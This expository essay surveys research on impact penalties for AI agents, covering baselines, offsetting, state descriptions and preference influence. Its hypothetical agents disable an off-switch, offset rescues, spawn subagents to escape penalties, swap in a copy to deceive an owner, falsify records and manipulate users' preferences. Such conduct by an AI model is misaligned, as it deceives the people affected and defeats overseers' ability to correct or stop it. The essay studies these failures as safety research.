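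More data does not help if the agent cannot represent what matters. When Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the type of floor surface from the agent's description of the state, it could no longer learn which places to avoid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method cannot be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reward close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows a wider range of true rewards, but someone still has to choose the prior. An agent that can ask questions may still start at a disadvantage, since Merker and colleagues found that a robot with beliefs based on poor teaching has to use its first questions to correct them.

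Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution over true rewards is itself hard to specify. They regard existing penalties as a way to find policies that work reasonably well without depending much on that distribution.

The strength of this reply depends on how much the owner loses from each mistake. Suppose the owner can throw out an unwanted vase without losing any points. If the robot needlessly protects such a vase, the owner loses only the 2 points for the detour. If the robot wrongly decides that the vase is unwanted, the owner loses 3, because they get 6 instead of 9, so needless protection is the less harmful mistake. But if the owner has no way to get rid of the vase, protecting an unwanted one leaves them with -1 instead of 6, a loss of 7, and wrongly deciding that the vase is unwanted does less harm.

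## First disagreement: what should change be measured against?

A robot that leaves things alone when in doubt still needs a baseline that defines what "alone" means. The worst-case argument ensures only that the owner does not end up much worse off than in that baseline. If the vase would break in the baseline, the robot can break it without penalty.

In an otherwise still room the choice of baseline hardly matters, because nothing changes until the robot acts. It matters once something else moves, such as a conveyor belt or a person. Researchers have mostly considered three baselines:

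- the starting state, which is the world as the agent found it
- inaction, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted
- stepwise inaction, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) connects each baseline with an assumption about why the world suits people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people have already arranged things well. The inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way will produce a good arrangement. The stepwise inaction baseline assumes that those processes, including other people, keep adjusting to what the agent does.

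### The starting state and interference

The starting state is easy to observe and requires no prediction. But an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state is also penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, so it gains by preventing them. In an earlier version of the sushi environment, Krakovna and colleagues let the agent reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it pushed the dish off the belt. When the penalty was relative reachability measured from the starting state, the agent pushed the dish off before the person could eat it.

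In their later work on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues gave a formal test for such interference. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the task reward set to zero so that only the penalty or bonus remains, any policy scores higher than the baseline policy. Here, saving the dish scores higher than doing nothing, so the agent has an incentive to interfere.

### Never acting, and offsetting

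The inaction baseline removes the agent's reason to take the dish, because the person eats it in the baseline too. But it creates a different problem when the task is to prevent something. In another of Krakovna's environments, a vase travels along a belt and will break when it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps.

Suppose the penalty depends only on whether the vase is intact or broken. With the starting state or inaction as the baseline, the agent loses 1 point for every step that the vase's condition differs from the baseline. With stepwise inaction, it loses 1 point for each action that changes whether the vase will eventually break. The vase breaks at step 5 if the agent does nothing, and at step 7 if the agent takes it off and then puts it back.

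| Behaviour | Task reward | Penalty, starting state | Penalty, inaction | Penalty, stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase and leave it | 50 | 0 | 16 | 1 |
| Rescue the vase, then put it back | 50 | 14 | 2 | 2 |

Under the inaction baseline, the agent scores 34 if it leaves the vase safe and 48 if it puts the vase back. It therefore collects its reward and then returns the vase to be destroyed, which researchers call offsetting. Reducing the penalty weight does not help, because putting the vase back incurs a smaller penalty than leaving it safe at any weight. A penalty that depends only on the final state does not help either, because an intact vase at the end still differs from the broken one in the baseline.

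The same problem arises on a larger scale in a discussion of *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, where an agent deflects an asteroid. The baseline is the world without the agent, in which the asteroid ends human activity. Everything people do afterwards therefore counts as a departure from the baseline, and the agent has an incentive to offset what they do. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can also do harm, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it. If the robot moved a desk last year and the owner has since wired the lamps around it, moving the desk back would disrupt that setup.

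### Stepwise inaction and the agent's own damage

Turner and colleagues proposed stepwise inaction to prevent offsetting. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it there, so putting it back counts as a change and incurs a penalty. In the table, leaving the vase safe scores 49 and putting it back scores 48. Doing nothing also never incurs a penalty.

In its simplest form, this baseline misses delayed effects, which is why one of Turner's agents disabled its off-switch. If the robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground, the broken vase is part of the baseline. The remedy is again to look several steps ahead. The agent simulates doing nothing from the state its action led to and from the state it would be in if it had not acted, then compares the two rollouts.

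Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later step, which misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step $k$ and weight each step by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot puts a vase on a belt where it will break two steps later, the steps on which the vase is broken have a total weight of 0.81, so the robot immediately incurs 81% of the penalty for smashing the vase outright.

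Even with rollouts, the agent has no reason to prevent damage after taking the action that will lead to it. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. Krakovna and colleagues use a version in which the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Suppose a broken vase carries a penalty of 5, and closing the door takes one step, which reduces the agent's reward by 1. With stepwise inaction, the agent receives the penalty of 5 when it opens the door, because the rollout assumes that it does nothing afterwards. Closing the door would reduce its reward by another 1 without removing that penalty, so the agent leaves it open. With the inaction baseline, closing the door avoids the penalty, so the agent closes it and is better off by 4.

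In another of Krakovna's examples, a car accelerates along a straight road towards a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. Once the car is moving, the collision is the default outcome, and braking may itself incur a penalty. Stuart Armstrong commented that such examples show that the penalty is inconsistent over time. In the door example, the agent would give up almost 5 points beforehand for a spring that shuts the door automatically, but once the door is open it will not give up 1 point to shut it.

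Armstrong also thought the agent needed to know what its effects mean, because killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is not. Krakovna replied that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect. The deviation measure can then assign a larger penalty to the pedestrian's death because it removes far more options.

Stepwise inaction also works poorly when stopping is dangerous. Suppose the delivery robot is holding a heavy box above the vase, and doing nothing means switching off its motors, which would drop the box and smash the vase. Because the vase is broken in the baseline, the robot can put the box down on top of it without penalty, and may even be penalized for carrying the box safely past. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem for a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized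 for spilling coffee in the car.

The inaction baseline avoids this if the robot starts empty-handed, but not if it starts in the middle of something. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving. They also criticise the rollouts, which assume that the agent stops after its next action. An agent considering a jump, for instance, cannot take into account that it will prepare for the landing. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead.

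### The gridworld comparisons

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility. For the last two, they tested one version that counted only losses and another that also counted gains. They gave each agent a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. In the table, "passes" means that the agent left the sushi alone, kept the rescued vase safe, or kept the box out of the corner.

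| Baseline | Deviation measure | Sushi | Vase on a belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | Passes | Passes only without discounting | Fails |
| Inaction | Relative reachability | Passes | Passes only without discounting and counting only losses | Passes |
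| Inaction | Attainable utility | Passes | Passes some of the time if it counts only losses | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | Passes | Passes | Passes |

An agent with no penalty did well with the sushi and the vase, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best possible result. The penalties therefore caused the failures in those two columns.

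The deviation measure can hide a fault in the baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so a measure that counts only irreversible losses does not penalize it, and the agent has nothing to offset. With the starting state as the baseline, unreachability passes the sushi test only because the moving belt keeps the penalty at its maximum whatever the agent does.

Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison using attainable utility and agents that planned nine steps ahead. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person. With the inaction baseline, it put a rescued vase back on the belt. With stepwise inaction, it did neither. The two studies got different results when the agent could disable its own off-switch. With the starting state as the baseline, all of Krakovna's agents left the switch alone, whereas Turner's disabled it.

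Stepwise inaction did best in both studies, but neither included a door that the agent should close behind it, so they tested the faults that stepwise inaction was designed to avoid but not the one it introduces. Because of the door example, Krakovna and colleagues recommended in 2020 comparing with inaction from the beginning instead. Other researchers have kept the stepwise version. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses it to avoid penalizing the same action more than once.

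### Telling good offsetting from bad

The agent should close the door but should not put the vase back on the belt, because the rescue was meant to keep the vase safe, whereas opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop. Neither the inaction baseline nor the stepwise inaction baseline distinguishes these two cases.

Vika proposes keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. Suppose the agent receives 3 for every step on which the vase is intact, instead of 50 once. Leaving the vase safe for 20 steps is worth $60 - 16 = 44$. Putting it back is worth only $18 - 2 = 16$, because the vase survives for six steps. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also lead the agent to ignore harmful side effects of the states it is rewarded for. Second, many tasks have no single state that marks their completion. Third,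 an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new incentive to avoid being switched off.

If changing the reward is not feasible, Vika suggests restarting the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a task reward. After the rescue, the agent would compare the world with one where it does nothing from then on and the vase is safe. On the way to the shop, the agent has not yet earned a reward, so it still has a reason to close the door. This works only if rewards are rare and mark real progress. If the agent earned a small reward for each step towards the shop, the baseline would restart with the door open.

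Another compromise limits how far back the comparison goes. Naiff and Goel consider an agent that plans a fixed number of steps and compares its plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent would close the door within that period and would not try to undo changes from years ago. But it might put the vase back if it had time, and it would miss harm that appears after the period ends.

Lindner and colleagues suggested using a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The agent would leave alone whatever follows from reaching the goal, and could undo everything else. It would leave the vase intact in the rescue, because that follows from the goal, but could close the door on the shopping trip, because opening it came before the goal. They left open how to extend this to tasks without a distinct goal state, and concluded in 2021 that offsetting was "still an unsolved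 problem".

### Agents that can predict and control a great deal

In the gridworlds, the agent has little effect on the rest of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein wrote about a very powerful AI, and compared the world with one in which nobody ever succeeds in turning it on. To make that world possible, they imagined that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. The AI should keep the world given $X$ similar to the world given $\neg X$, the event that the gas blocks the signal. People who saw the AI fail to start would probably try again, which complicates the comparison.

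To compare the two worlds, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest choosing millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V$ stands for one combination of their values, the penalty is

$$\max_V \left| P(V \mid X) - P(V \mid \neg X) \right|$$

The AI does not have to control or measure these quantities precisely. The hope is that it could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. Another proposed measure of impact is how much data about the future an ideal observer would need to tell whether the AI had been on. The more data the observer needs, the smaller the impact.

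Comparing probabilities helps in a chaotic world. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because the voter eats apricots instead of biscuits, Alice wins instead of Bob. Nobody could have predicted this, so the probabilities hardly differ and the penalty is small.

If the agent instead compares one exact course of events with another, the comparison includes the changes in weather that almost any movement eventually causes. Lindner and colleagues expect such an agent either to do nothing or, if the designer lowers the penalty weight enough for it to act, to cause real damage that the measure cannot distinguish from chaotic change. The problem gets worse as the agent predicts more accurately. If the penalty also has a maximum and every action reaches it, deliberately causing a hurricane incurs no more penalty than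 crossing the room.

However, comparing probabilities can miss changes that comparing exact events would catch. Suppose a visitor knocks over the vase one time in ten. A robot that keeps the visitor out, then smashes the vase itself one time in ten, leaves the probabilities unchanged and incurs no penalty. Comparing the robot's behaviour with what the visitor would have done on that visit would reveal both the interference and the damage. A researcher can make this comparison in a simulator by replaying the visit with the same random numbers, but not in a real room.

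A capable AI could also take offsetting much further, lowering its penalty by keeping the world on the course it would have followed without the AI. For instance, it might build a system to control the weather so that the AI's movements do not disturb it, or manipulate its designers into doing what they would have done if the AI had never started.

Suppose an AI's task is to cure a disease that kills 1,000 people a year in one city, and the number of deaths is one of the quantities compared. The AI can cancel the cure's effect on this number by causing 1,000 other deaths or, if the number comes from an official register, by falsifying it. The designer could exempt all effects of the cure from the penalty, but this would also exempt the effects of a cure that copies itself and spreads out of control. To exempt only the welcome effects, the designer has to decide which ones are welcome.

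Armstrong and Levinstein's proposal avoids some of this. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and a stock is picked at random if the AI is switched off. They compare only worlds in which the chosen stock outperforms all the others. Without the AI, this happens one time in 1,000, so the baseline is a world in which the owner was lucky. The AI can make success much more likely without penalty, but any other effect still counts. For the vase on the belt, the equivalent baseline is a world in which the vase happened to survive, so the agent has no reason to put it back. The method works only if success is possible without the AI and easy to recognise.

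### Two agents that excuse each other

Armstrong also noticed a problem with any baseline in which one agent does nothing and others carry on. Suppose two delivery robots have the same job, and each will do it if the other does not. The penalty for changing the vase's condition is 5. If each robot expects the other to take the short route, the vase is broken in both baselines. Each can then break the vase without penalty and score 6, while the long route scores $4 - 5 = -1$ because it leaves the vase intact. If each expects the other to take the long route, the short route scores 1 and the long route 4, so both take the long route. The penalty does not determine which of these happens. A robot could also avoid the penalty by first building a careless backup that would break the vase if the robot did nothing.

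Philosophers call this structure preemption, in which one cause acts before another that would have had the same result. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) discusses Batman, who dies of a heart attack but would have been no better off without it. Comparing his death with what would otherwise have happened implies that the heart attack did no harm. The paper's definition of harm instead requires that the event caused the outcome, under a formal definition of causation that handles such cases, and that the outcome was worse than a default. By that standard, the robot that breaks the vase causes the damage whether or not a second robot was ready to break it. But the agent needs a causal model of its surroundings, and somebody still has to choose the default.

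Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist. Each delivery robot would then plan as though the other were off, and would count the broken vase as its own doing. They also use this indifference to let two AIs, Alice and Bob, deflect an asteroid with a laser. Alice supplies one coordinate and Bob supplies the other. Each cares only about worlds in which the other is off and the laser therefore misses, so supplying the correct coordinate has little impact. In reality both are on, and the laser hits. The scheme fails if the two are robots that can see each other, because each would have to act on an assumption it can see is false. Armstrong and Levinstein say that their indifference remedy patches one particular problem and doesn't prove there are no others.

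An agent can also avoid a penalty by delegating. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues that a subagent, a second agent that the first one creates, completely undermines every impact measure under stepwise inaction. Once the subagent is running, the original agent can do nothing, which never incurs a penalty, while the subagent does the work. Delegating doesn't avoid the penalty under the inaction baseline if the measure concerns the state of the world. The subagent would not exist if the original agent had never acted, so its effects still count.

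### Can "doing nothing" be neutral?

Lindner and colleagues judged in 2021 that both inaction and stepwise inaction have serious gaps. Stepwise inaction removes harmful offsetting, but it also removes useful offsetting. In their view, researchers must still find a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control, such as driving, before using impact penalties there. They also knew of no working method that compares probabilities instead of single courses of events.

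An expert can design a safe default, such as following the road, for a particular task, but this takes time and is not always feasible. The expert must also decide what is safe. For the robot with the heavy box, doing nothing could mean switching off the motors, holding still or handing the box to a person. Anyone who rejects the first option because the box would fall on the vase has already decided that the vase should survive.

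In a comment on Krakovna's post, adamShimi suggested that the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, and asked whether a penalty could take this into account. Krakovna answered that a baseline describes what happens by default. It is meant to exclude effects the agent did not cause, such as a death that occurs while the AI is switched off. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment. Turner suggested training a simpler policy to represent what should normally happen and using it in place of inaction.

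Krakovna's answer works best for an agent that nobody relies on yet. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes a case in which Alice does not give Bob golf clubs. If she had no obligation to, the default is that he gets nothing, so she has not harmed him. If she was obliged to, the default is that he gets them, so she has. The physical events are the same in both cases, so choosing the default requires a moral judgement. Similarly, a robot that people rely on to carry medicine may do harm by standing still.

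Other recent work makes the choice of baseline explicit. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for harm relative to a reference action, which the designer can specify or take from a baseline policy. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts the default action in a contract, so that an operator cannot see the charge for an action and then lower it by choosing a different default. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* cites a proposal to compare an agent's performance with that of an agent that always delegates to a human. This avoids the problem of the falling box if a person can take over in time, but it makes the baseline depend on that person's skill and values.

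A fair test of the baselines would include a door to close and a rescued vase to leave alone, in a room where people also move things. It would also include a task that is dangerous to interrupt and a second agent ready to take over. The researchers would have to fix the penalty weight without looking at the hidden score. They could also ask several engineers to define "doing nothing" separately, without telling them what the owner values. If the agents built from these definitions behaved alike, defining "doing nothing" would need little judgement about values. If some dropped the box and others held on to it, the designer would also have to learn from the owner which default to use.

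## Second disagreement: does value depend on the state, and on which description of it?

The baseline is what the designer compares the room with. The comparison protects the owner only if the designer's description of the state includes what the owner values. But people also care about how a state came about, and their preferences can change while the agent works.

### Consent, promises and fairness

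Suppose the robot can lift the vase aside, carry the box through and put the vase back exactly where it was, and that this route is worth 5. The long route is worth only 4 and leaves the room in the same state, so a robot penalised only for the final state does better by lifting the vase. But the owner may have asked the robot never to touch it. The final state doesn't show whether the robot obeyed, so an owner who minds cares about the history. History also matters if the owner has promised the vase to a neighbour, because giving it to a stranger, which would otherwise be harmless, then breaks the promise.

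Fairness conflicts with a utility over final states more directly. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal claims to the vase. Let $u_A$ be the utility of the state in which Ann has it and $u_B$ the utility of the state in which Ben does. If a coin toss decides, the expected utility is $(u_A + u_B)/2$, which is never higher than the larger of $u_A$ and $u_B$. So no utility over final states can make the coin toss better than both giving the vase to Ann and giving it to Ben, although many people would prefer the toss to either.

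A designer can keep the premise that value depends on the state by including the history in the state. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that this always works. The proof enlarges each state to include everything that has happened so far, gives no reward until the end, and then gives a reward equal to the utility of the whole history. A policy is optimal in the enlarged model exactly when it is optimal for the original utility over histories. "Ann won the coin toss" and "somebody picked Ann" are now different states, so they can have different values.

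However, every action now changes the state permanently. If the robot has four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about a million complete histories, and each ends in a different state. Once the robot has waved an arm, it can never reach a state whose record begins with standing still. Relative reachability, measured against doing nothing, then gives waving an arm the same penalty as smashing the vase, because after either action the robot can no longer reach any of the states it could have reached after doing nothing.

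To avoid this, the designer needs a distance that ignores most of the record. For example, the order of the robot's steps might count as nothing and touching the vase without permission as 0.3 units. With the earlier penalty weight of 5, lifting the vase scores $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$, so the robot takes the long route. If touching the vase counts as only 0.1 units, lifting it scores 4.5 and the robot lifts it. The theorem gives no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.1. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that their own construction doesn't help anyone decide what the utility should be. The worst-case argument therefore holds against the objection about histories only if the designer can say roughly how much a broken promise or an ignored request could matter.

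### The same act under different descriptions

The spinning fan that Amodei and colleagues mention raises a similar problem even if only the present matters. If the state records the angle of the blades, it changes at every moment, and a robot penalised for departures from the starting state has a reason to stop the fan. If the state records the fan's speed instead, it stays constant while the fan spins, and stopping the fan changes it. Comparing the room with how it would have been without the robot only partly helps. If the robot brushes past and slows the fan by 1%, after 50 turns the blades are half a turn from where they would have been.

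The description can also reverse the order in which a penalty ranks ordinary acts. The figures below are rough estimates for a single room.

| Act | Mass times distance moved (kg m) | Objects broken | Objects now in a different room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break a 1 kg vase | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Carry the vase to the next room | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Push a 50 kg sofa one metre | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Open a window and let the air out | 300 | 0 | 0 |

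A robot that had to do one of these things would break the vase under the first measure. Under the second, it would do any of them except break the vase. Under the third, the only one it would avoid is carrying the vase next door. Adjusting the penalty weight can't fix this, since the weight multiplies every figure in a column by the same amount.

The penalty doesn't protect anything the description leaves out, because two states with the same description are a distance of zero apart. For example, if the description records only which room each object is in, an intact vase and a broken one have the same description. $L \times 0$ is then zero for any Lipschitz constant $L$, so it can't cover the loss of 5.

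Too much detail in the state description causes the opposite problem. Krakovna has worried that random auxiliary rewards over a detailed physical state would depend mostly on things people do not care about, like air currents. An agent that cannot perceive the air in such detail would avoid this problem. But it might miss a poisonous gas, so the designer can't simply limit the agent's perception to what people can see.

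In a note to the post, TurnTrout accepts any description of the state that can represent what people care about, which rules out one that treats everything as a single state. Such a description is enough to define attainable utility. Defining a distance between states requires more, because the designer must also decide how far apart the states are.

A description that works today can also go out of date. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, gave the example of land ownership, which people once treated as covering everything above a plot "to an indefinite extent, upwards". This worked until there were aircraft. Under the old description, a penalty for entering other people's property would then have applied to every plot an aircraft flew over. Sotala argues that people form concepts as tools for getting what they need, and revise them when new possibilities make the old ones unhelpful. If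 so, a designer will have to update the description over time, especially if the agent itself creates new possibilities.

### When every act changes everything

If the description is detailed enough, almost any act affects almost everything. Moving a thumb, for example, very slightly changes the gravitational pull on distant atoms. A penalty that counts how many variables an act affects would therefore be at its maximum for every act, and would no longer influence which route the robot takes.

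Measuring the size of each effect helps at first, but in a chaotic system such as the weather, small differences grow. Suppose a passing robot displaces some air by a millimetre, and this difference doubles every two days until it reaches 1,000 kilometres, the scale of a large weather system. This billionfold increase takes about 30 doublings, or 60 days. A slammed door that displaces air by a metre reaches that scale 20 days sooner. From day 60 onwards, the two acts have the same measured effect.

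A designer could give later days less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the days from day 60 onwards have about 0.002 of the total weight, so the effects of chaos hardly count, but the harm from a poison that takes 60 days to make anyone ill hardly counts either.

Testing may not reveal the problem. An agent with a simple model of the world may predict that walking across a room affects little besides its own position, and so avoid the vase as intended. If it later learns more physics, it may predict that every act has the maximum impact. The penalty would then stop influencing its choices, possibly after the agent had become too capable for anyone to switch off.

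One proposal is to count only foreseeable effects. The robot can foresee that walking into the vase will break it, but not which storms will follow from its steps. Armstrong and Levinstein's suggested comparison of probabilities is a version of this idea. Under this proposal, however, an agent may cause harm without penalty if it cannot predict the details.

Suppose a gas leak will kill exactly one of the 1,000 people in a building, and each is equally likely to be the victim. Each person's probability of death rises by only 0.001, so a penalty equal to the largest such change is tiny. If the designer also includes the event "somebody in the building dies", its probability rises from 0 to 1, and the penalty becomes 1. Whether an effect counts as foreseeable therefore also depends on the description, and the designer has to know to include the number of deaths in it.

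Krakovna also feared that exempting unpredictable effects would encourage an agent to cause them deliberately. The easiest remedy she could see was to restrict the agent's ability to model the effects of its actions, which would also make the agent less useful.

### Values that refer to a person's picture of the world

These difficulties arise on the assumption that people's values refer to something in the agent's description, whether atoms, objects or deaths. John Wentworth questions this assumption in *The Pointers Problem*. Wentworth treats a person's utility as a function of variables in that person's own model of the world. Most of these variables are latent, meaning that the person infers them instead of observing them directly. People care about trees and other people's happiness, not about the light reaching their eyes. Some also care about things that may not exist. Someone who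 values the happiness of ghosts wants ghosts to actually be happy, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do about that value.

Let $X$ stand for the variables in the person's model and $u(X)$ for their utility. An agent could try to preserve the person's estimate of their utility, $\mathbb{E}[u(X)]$, or the actual value $u(X)$. Suppose the vase came from the owner's grandparent and is worth 5 to the owner, while an identical copy is worth 0. The robot breaks the original while the owner is out.

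| What the robot does next | Change in the value the owner believes they have | Change in actual value |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner | -5 | -5 |
| Secretly puts a copy in its place | 0 | -5 |

An agent that preserves the believed value incurs a penalty of 5 for telling the truth and none for the deception. Wentworth made this objection to attainable utility in a comment on TurnTrout, arguing that a person who is easily convinced that ghosts are happy has a high attainable estimate. Turner agreed and added a more dangerous case, in which a person is about to realise that they are driving towards a cliff. Realising this would lower their estimate of what they can attain, so an AI acting to keep the estimate high would distract them.

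Preserving actual value avoids the incentive to deceive, but the agent must then work out what in the world corresponds to each variable in the person's model. According to *The Pointers Problem*, the agent may make bad predictions if it relies on the person's model, but if it uses a better model of its own, the variables the person cares about may not be defined in it. Watching the person doesn't resolve this. For example, people care about the happiness of strangers they'll never meet, but since their choices don't affect those strangers, their behaviour gives no evidence that they care.

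The problem is easier for some values than for others. Wentworth notes that even an alien could recognise trees as a repeating pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict others. The same is probably true of vases. In these cases, the owner's utility can be translated into a utility over the agent's states, and the bound applies. "The vase from my grandparent" is harder because it depends on where the vase came from, but a record of the object's history could identify it. For ghosts there may be no translation, in which case $|u(s) - u(s')|$ has no definite value to bound.

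Turner accepted that attainable utility theory was not yet precise enough to serve as an AI's explicit objective. Attainable utility preservation instead penalises the agent for changes in its own abilities, as defined in its own model. The method therefore doesn't have to interpret anyone's belief in ghosts, but it has no term for the difference between the original vase and the copy.

### When the agent changes what people want

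A person's preferences are also part of the world, so an agent can change them. Suppose the vase is worth +5 to its owner until the robot persuades the owner that it is ugly, which changes its value to -5. The long route is better under the owner's original preferences, but the short route is better under the new ones. If the distance between states ignores the owner's opinions, the robot can change those opinions without penalty.

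Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a penalty on such changes. Their recommender shows a user a selection of items, and the user picks one. Both the item $x_t$ and the user's preferences $u_t$ are lists of numbers, and the value of the item to the user is their product, $x_t \cdot u_t$. The researchers compare the preferences that the recommender induces with preferences the user might have had under a "safe shift", a change that the designers trust not to be especially harmful:

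$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t \cdot u_t - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

For example, suppose the first number measures interest in cooking and the second measures interest in conspiracy theories. A user starts at $(1, 0)$ and, after months of recommendations, is at $(0, 1)$. The user then picks a conspiracy video, which is also $(0, 1)$. The video is worth 1 by the user's current preferences and 0 by the original ones, so each such choice adds 1 to $D$.

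The researchers used two baselines. The first was the user's initial preferences, a baseline they called very crude because nobody wants a recommender designed to keep people's tastes fixed. The second was how preferences would shift if the user saw random items, which they treated as an approximation to having no recommender. To estimate both, they trained a model on past interactions to predict how preferences would evolve under a new recommender.

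They tested the method on simulated users whose choices became more predictable when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could gain by shifting users toward those preferences. The table shows total engagement, evaluated under three sets of preferences, for systems trained with direct access to the simulated users.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random items |
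|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that their earlier selves would have valued at slightly below zero. The penalty reduced its engagement by about 30% and largely removed this effect. Results were similar when the recommender trained only on the learned model of users. However, the last two columns measure what the penalised systems were trained to improve, so the experiment shows that a recommender can learn to respect a chosen baseline, but not that real users would be better off.

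The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues examines the choice of baseline more generally. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at -100, but the exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. The paper compares eight objectives, and each either permits undesirable influence in some example or is so cautious that the AI often does nothing.

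One objective requires the AI to let Bob's preferences evolve exactly as they would have without it. Under this objective, inaction was the only optimal policy in most of the paper's examples. Another objective allows influence, but only if every version of Bob that the AI could bring about would rate the policy at least as highly as inaction. This resembles the worst-case comparison that leads to an impact penalty, with Bob's possible selves in place of the unknown utilities. In the conspiracy example, the AI does nothing under this objective as well.

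Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems welcome, such as that of a child who hates practising the violin and grows up to love it. No distance computed from the numbers alone can therefore distinguish manipulation from education.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, regard influence on preferences as unavoidable and propose to limit it. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ a baseline policy. They define the AI's influence at time $t$ as the distance between the average preferences under the two policies:

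$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

The sum of $\Delta(t)$ over time must not exceed a budget $B$, and no single $\Delta(t)$ may exceed a limit $\delta_{\max}$. Suppose the budget is 1 and the limit is 0.2. An AI that shifts a person's preferences by 0.1 in the first step and then leaves them there uses up the budget in ten steps, although nothing has changed since the first. Kanwal and Tran describe the second limit as one on the speed of change, but their formula limits the gap from the baseline, however slowly that gap grows. Comparing averages also misses influence that cancels out. If an AI is equally likely to push a person half a unit in either of two opposite political directions, the measured influence is zero.

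Kanwal and Tran leave open the choice of distance and baseline, which involves value judgements. Minimal intervention may be a suitable baseline for a recommender, while for a teaching program they suggest comparison with a human tutor. They acknowledge that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when people's preferences are already developing in harmful ways, as in addiction. A system would use up its budget by helping somebody stop smoking, just as it would by encouraging them to start.

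### Can a penalty do without human values?

All these cases require value judgements, which supports Rohin Shah's doubt that a penalty free of human values can prevent every catastrophe and still leave an AI useful. Krakovna largely shares this doubt. On AXRP, host Daniel Filan contrasted a butterfly whose wingbeat changes the weather a year later with somebody who deliberately steers a hurricane into a city. Both change the weather everywhere, and Filan asked what distinguishes them except that people care more about the second.

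In its strictest form, the objection applies to any designer who assumes nothing about the utility. Suppose people had valued human superiority at board games above almost everything else. A program that beat the world champion at Go would then have been a catastrophe, even with the same moves on the same computers. A penalty that ignores values must treat that world and ours alike, so it either permits the catastrophe or forbids a harmless program. The Lipschitz assumption avoids this problem only because it is an assumption about what people value.

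Turner replied to Shah that it is hard to tell "it really can't be done" from "I don't presently see how to do it", and that people had been too quick to call earlier problems with impact measures insoluble. Turner also argued that attainable utility preservation partly accounts for people's wishes without learning them. If people dislike a plan, they are more likely to switch the agent off, which reduces its attainable utility and so increases the penalty. If an agent's attainable utility is 0.81 and a plan creates a 50% chance that people will switch it off, the extra penalty is about 0.4. Shah answered that the more the method depends on this effect, the less independent of human values it is. The effect also requires people to notice the plan and be able to stop it.

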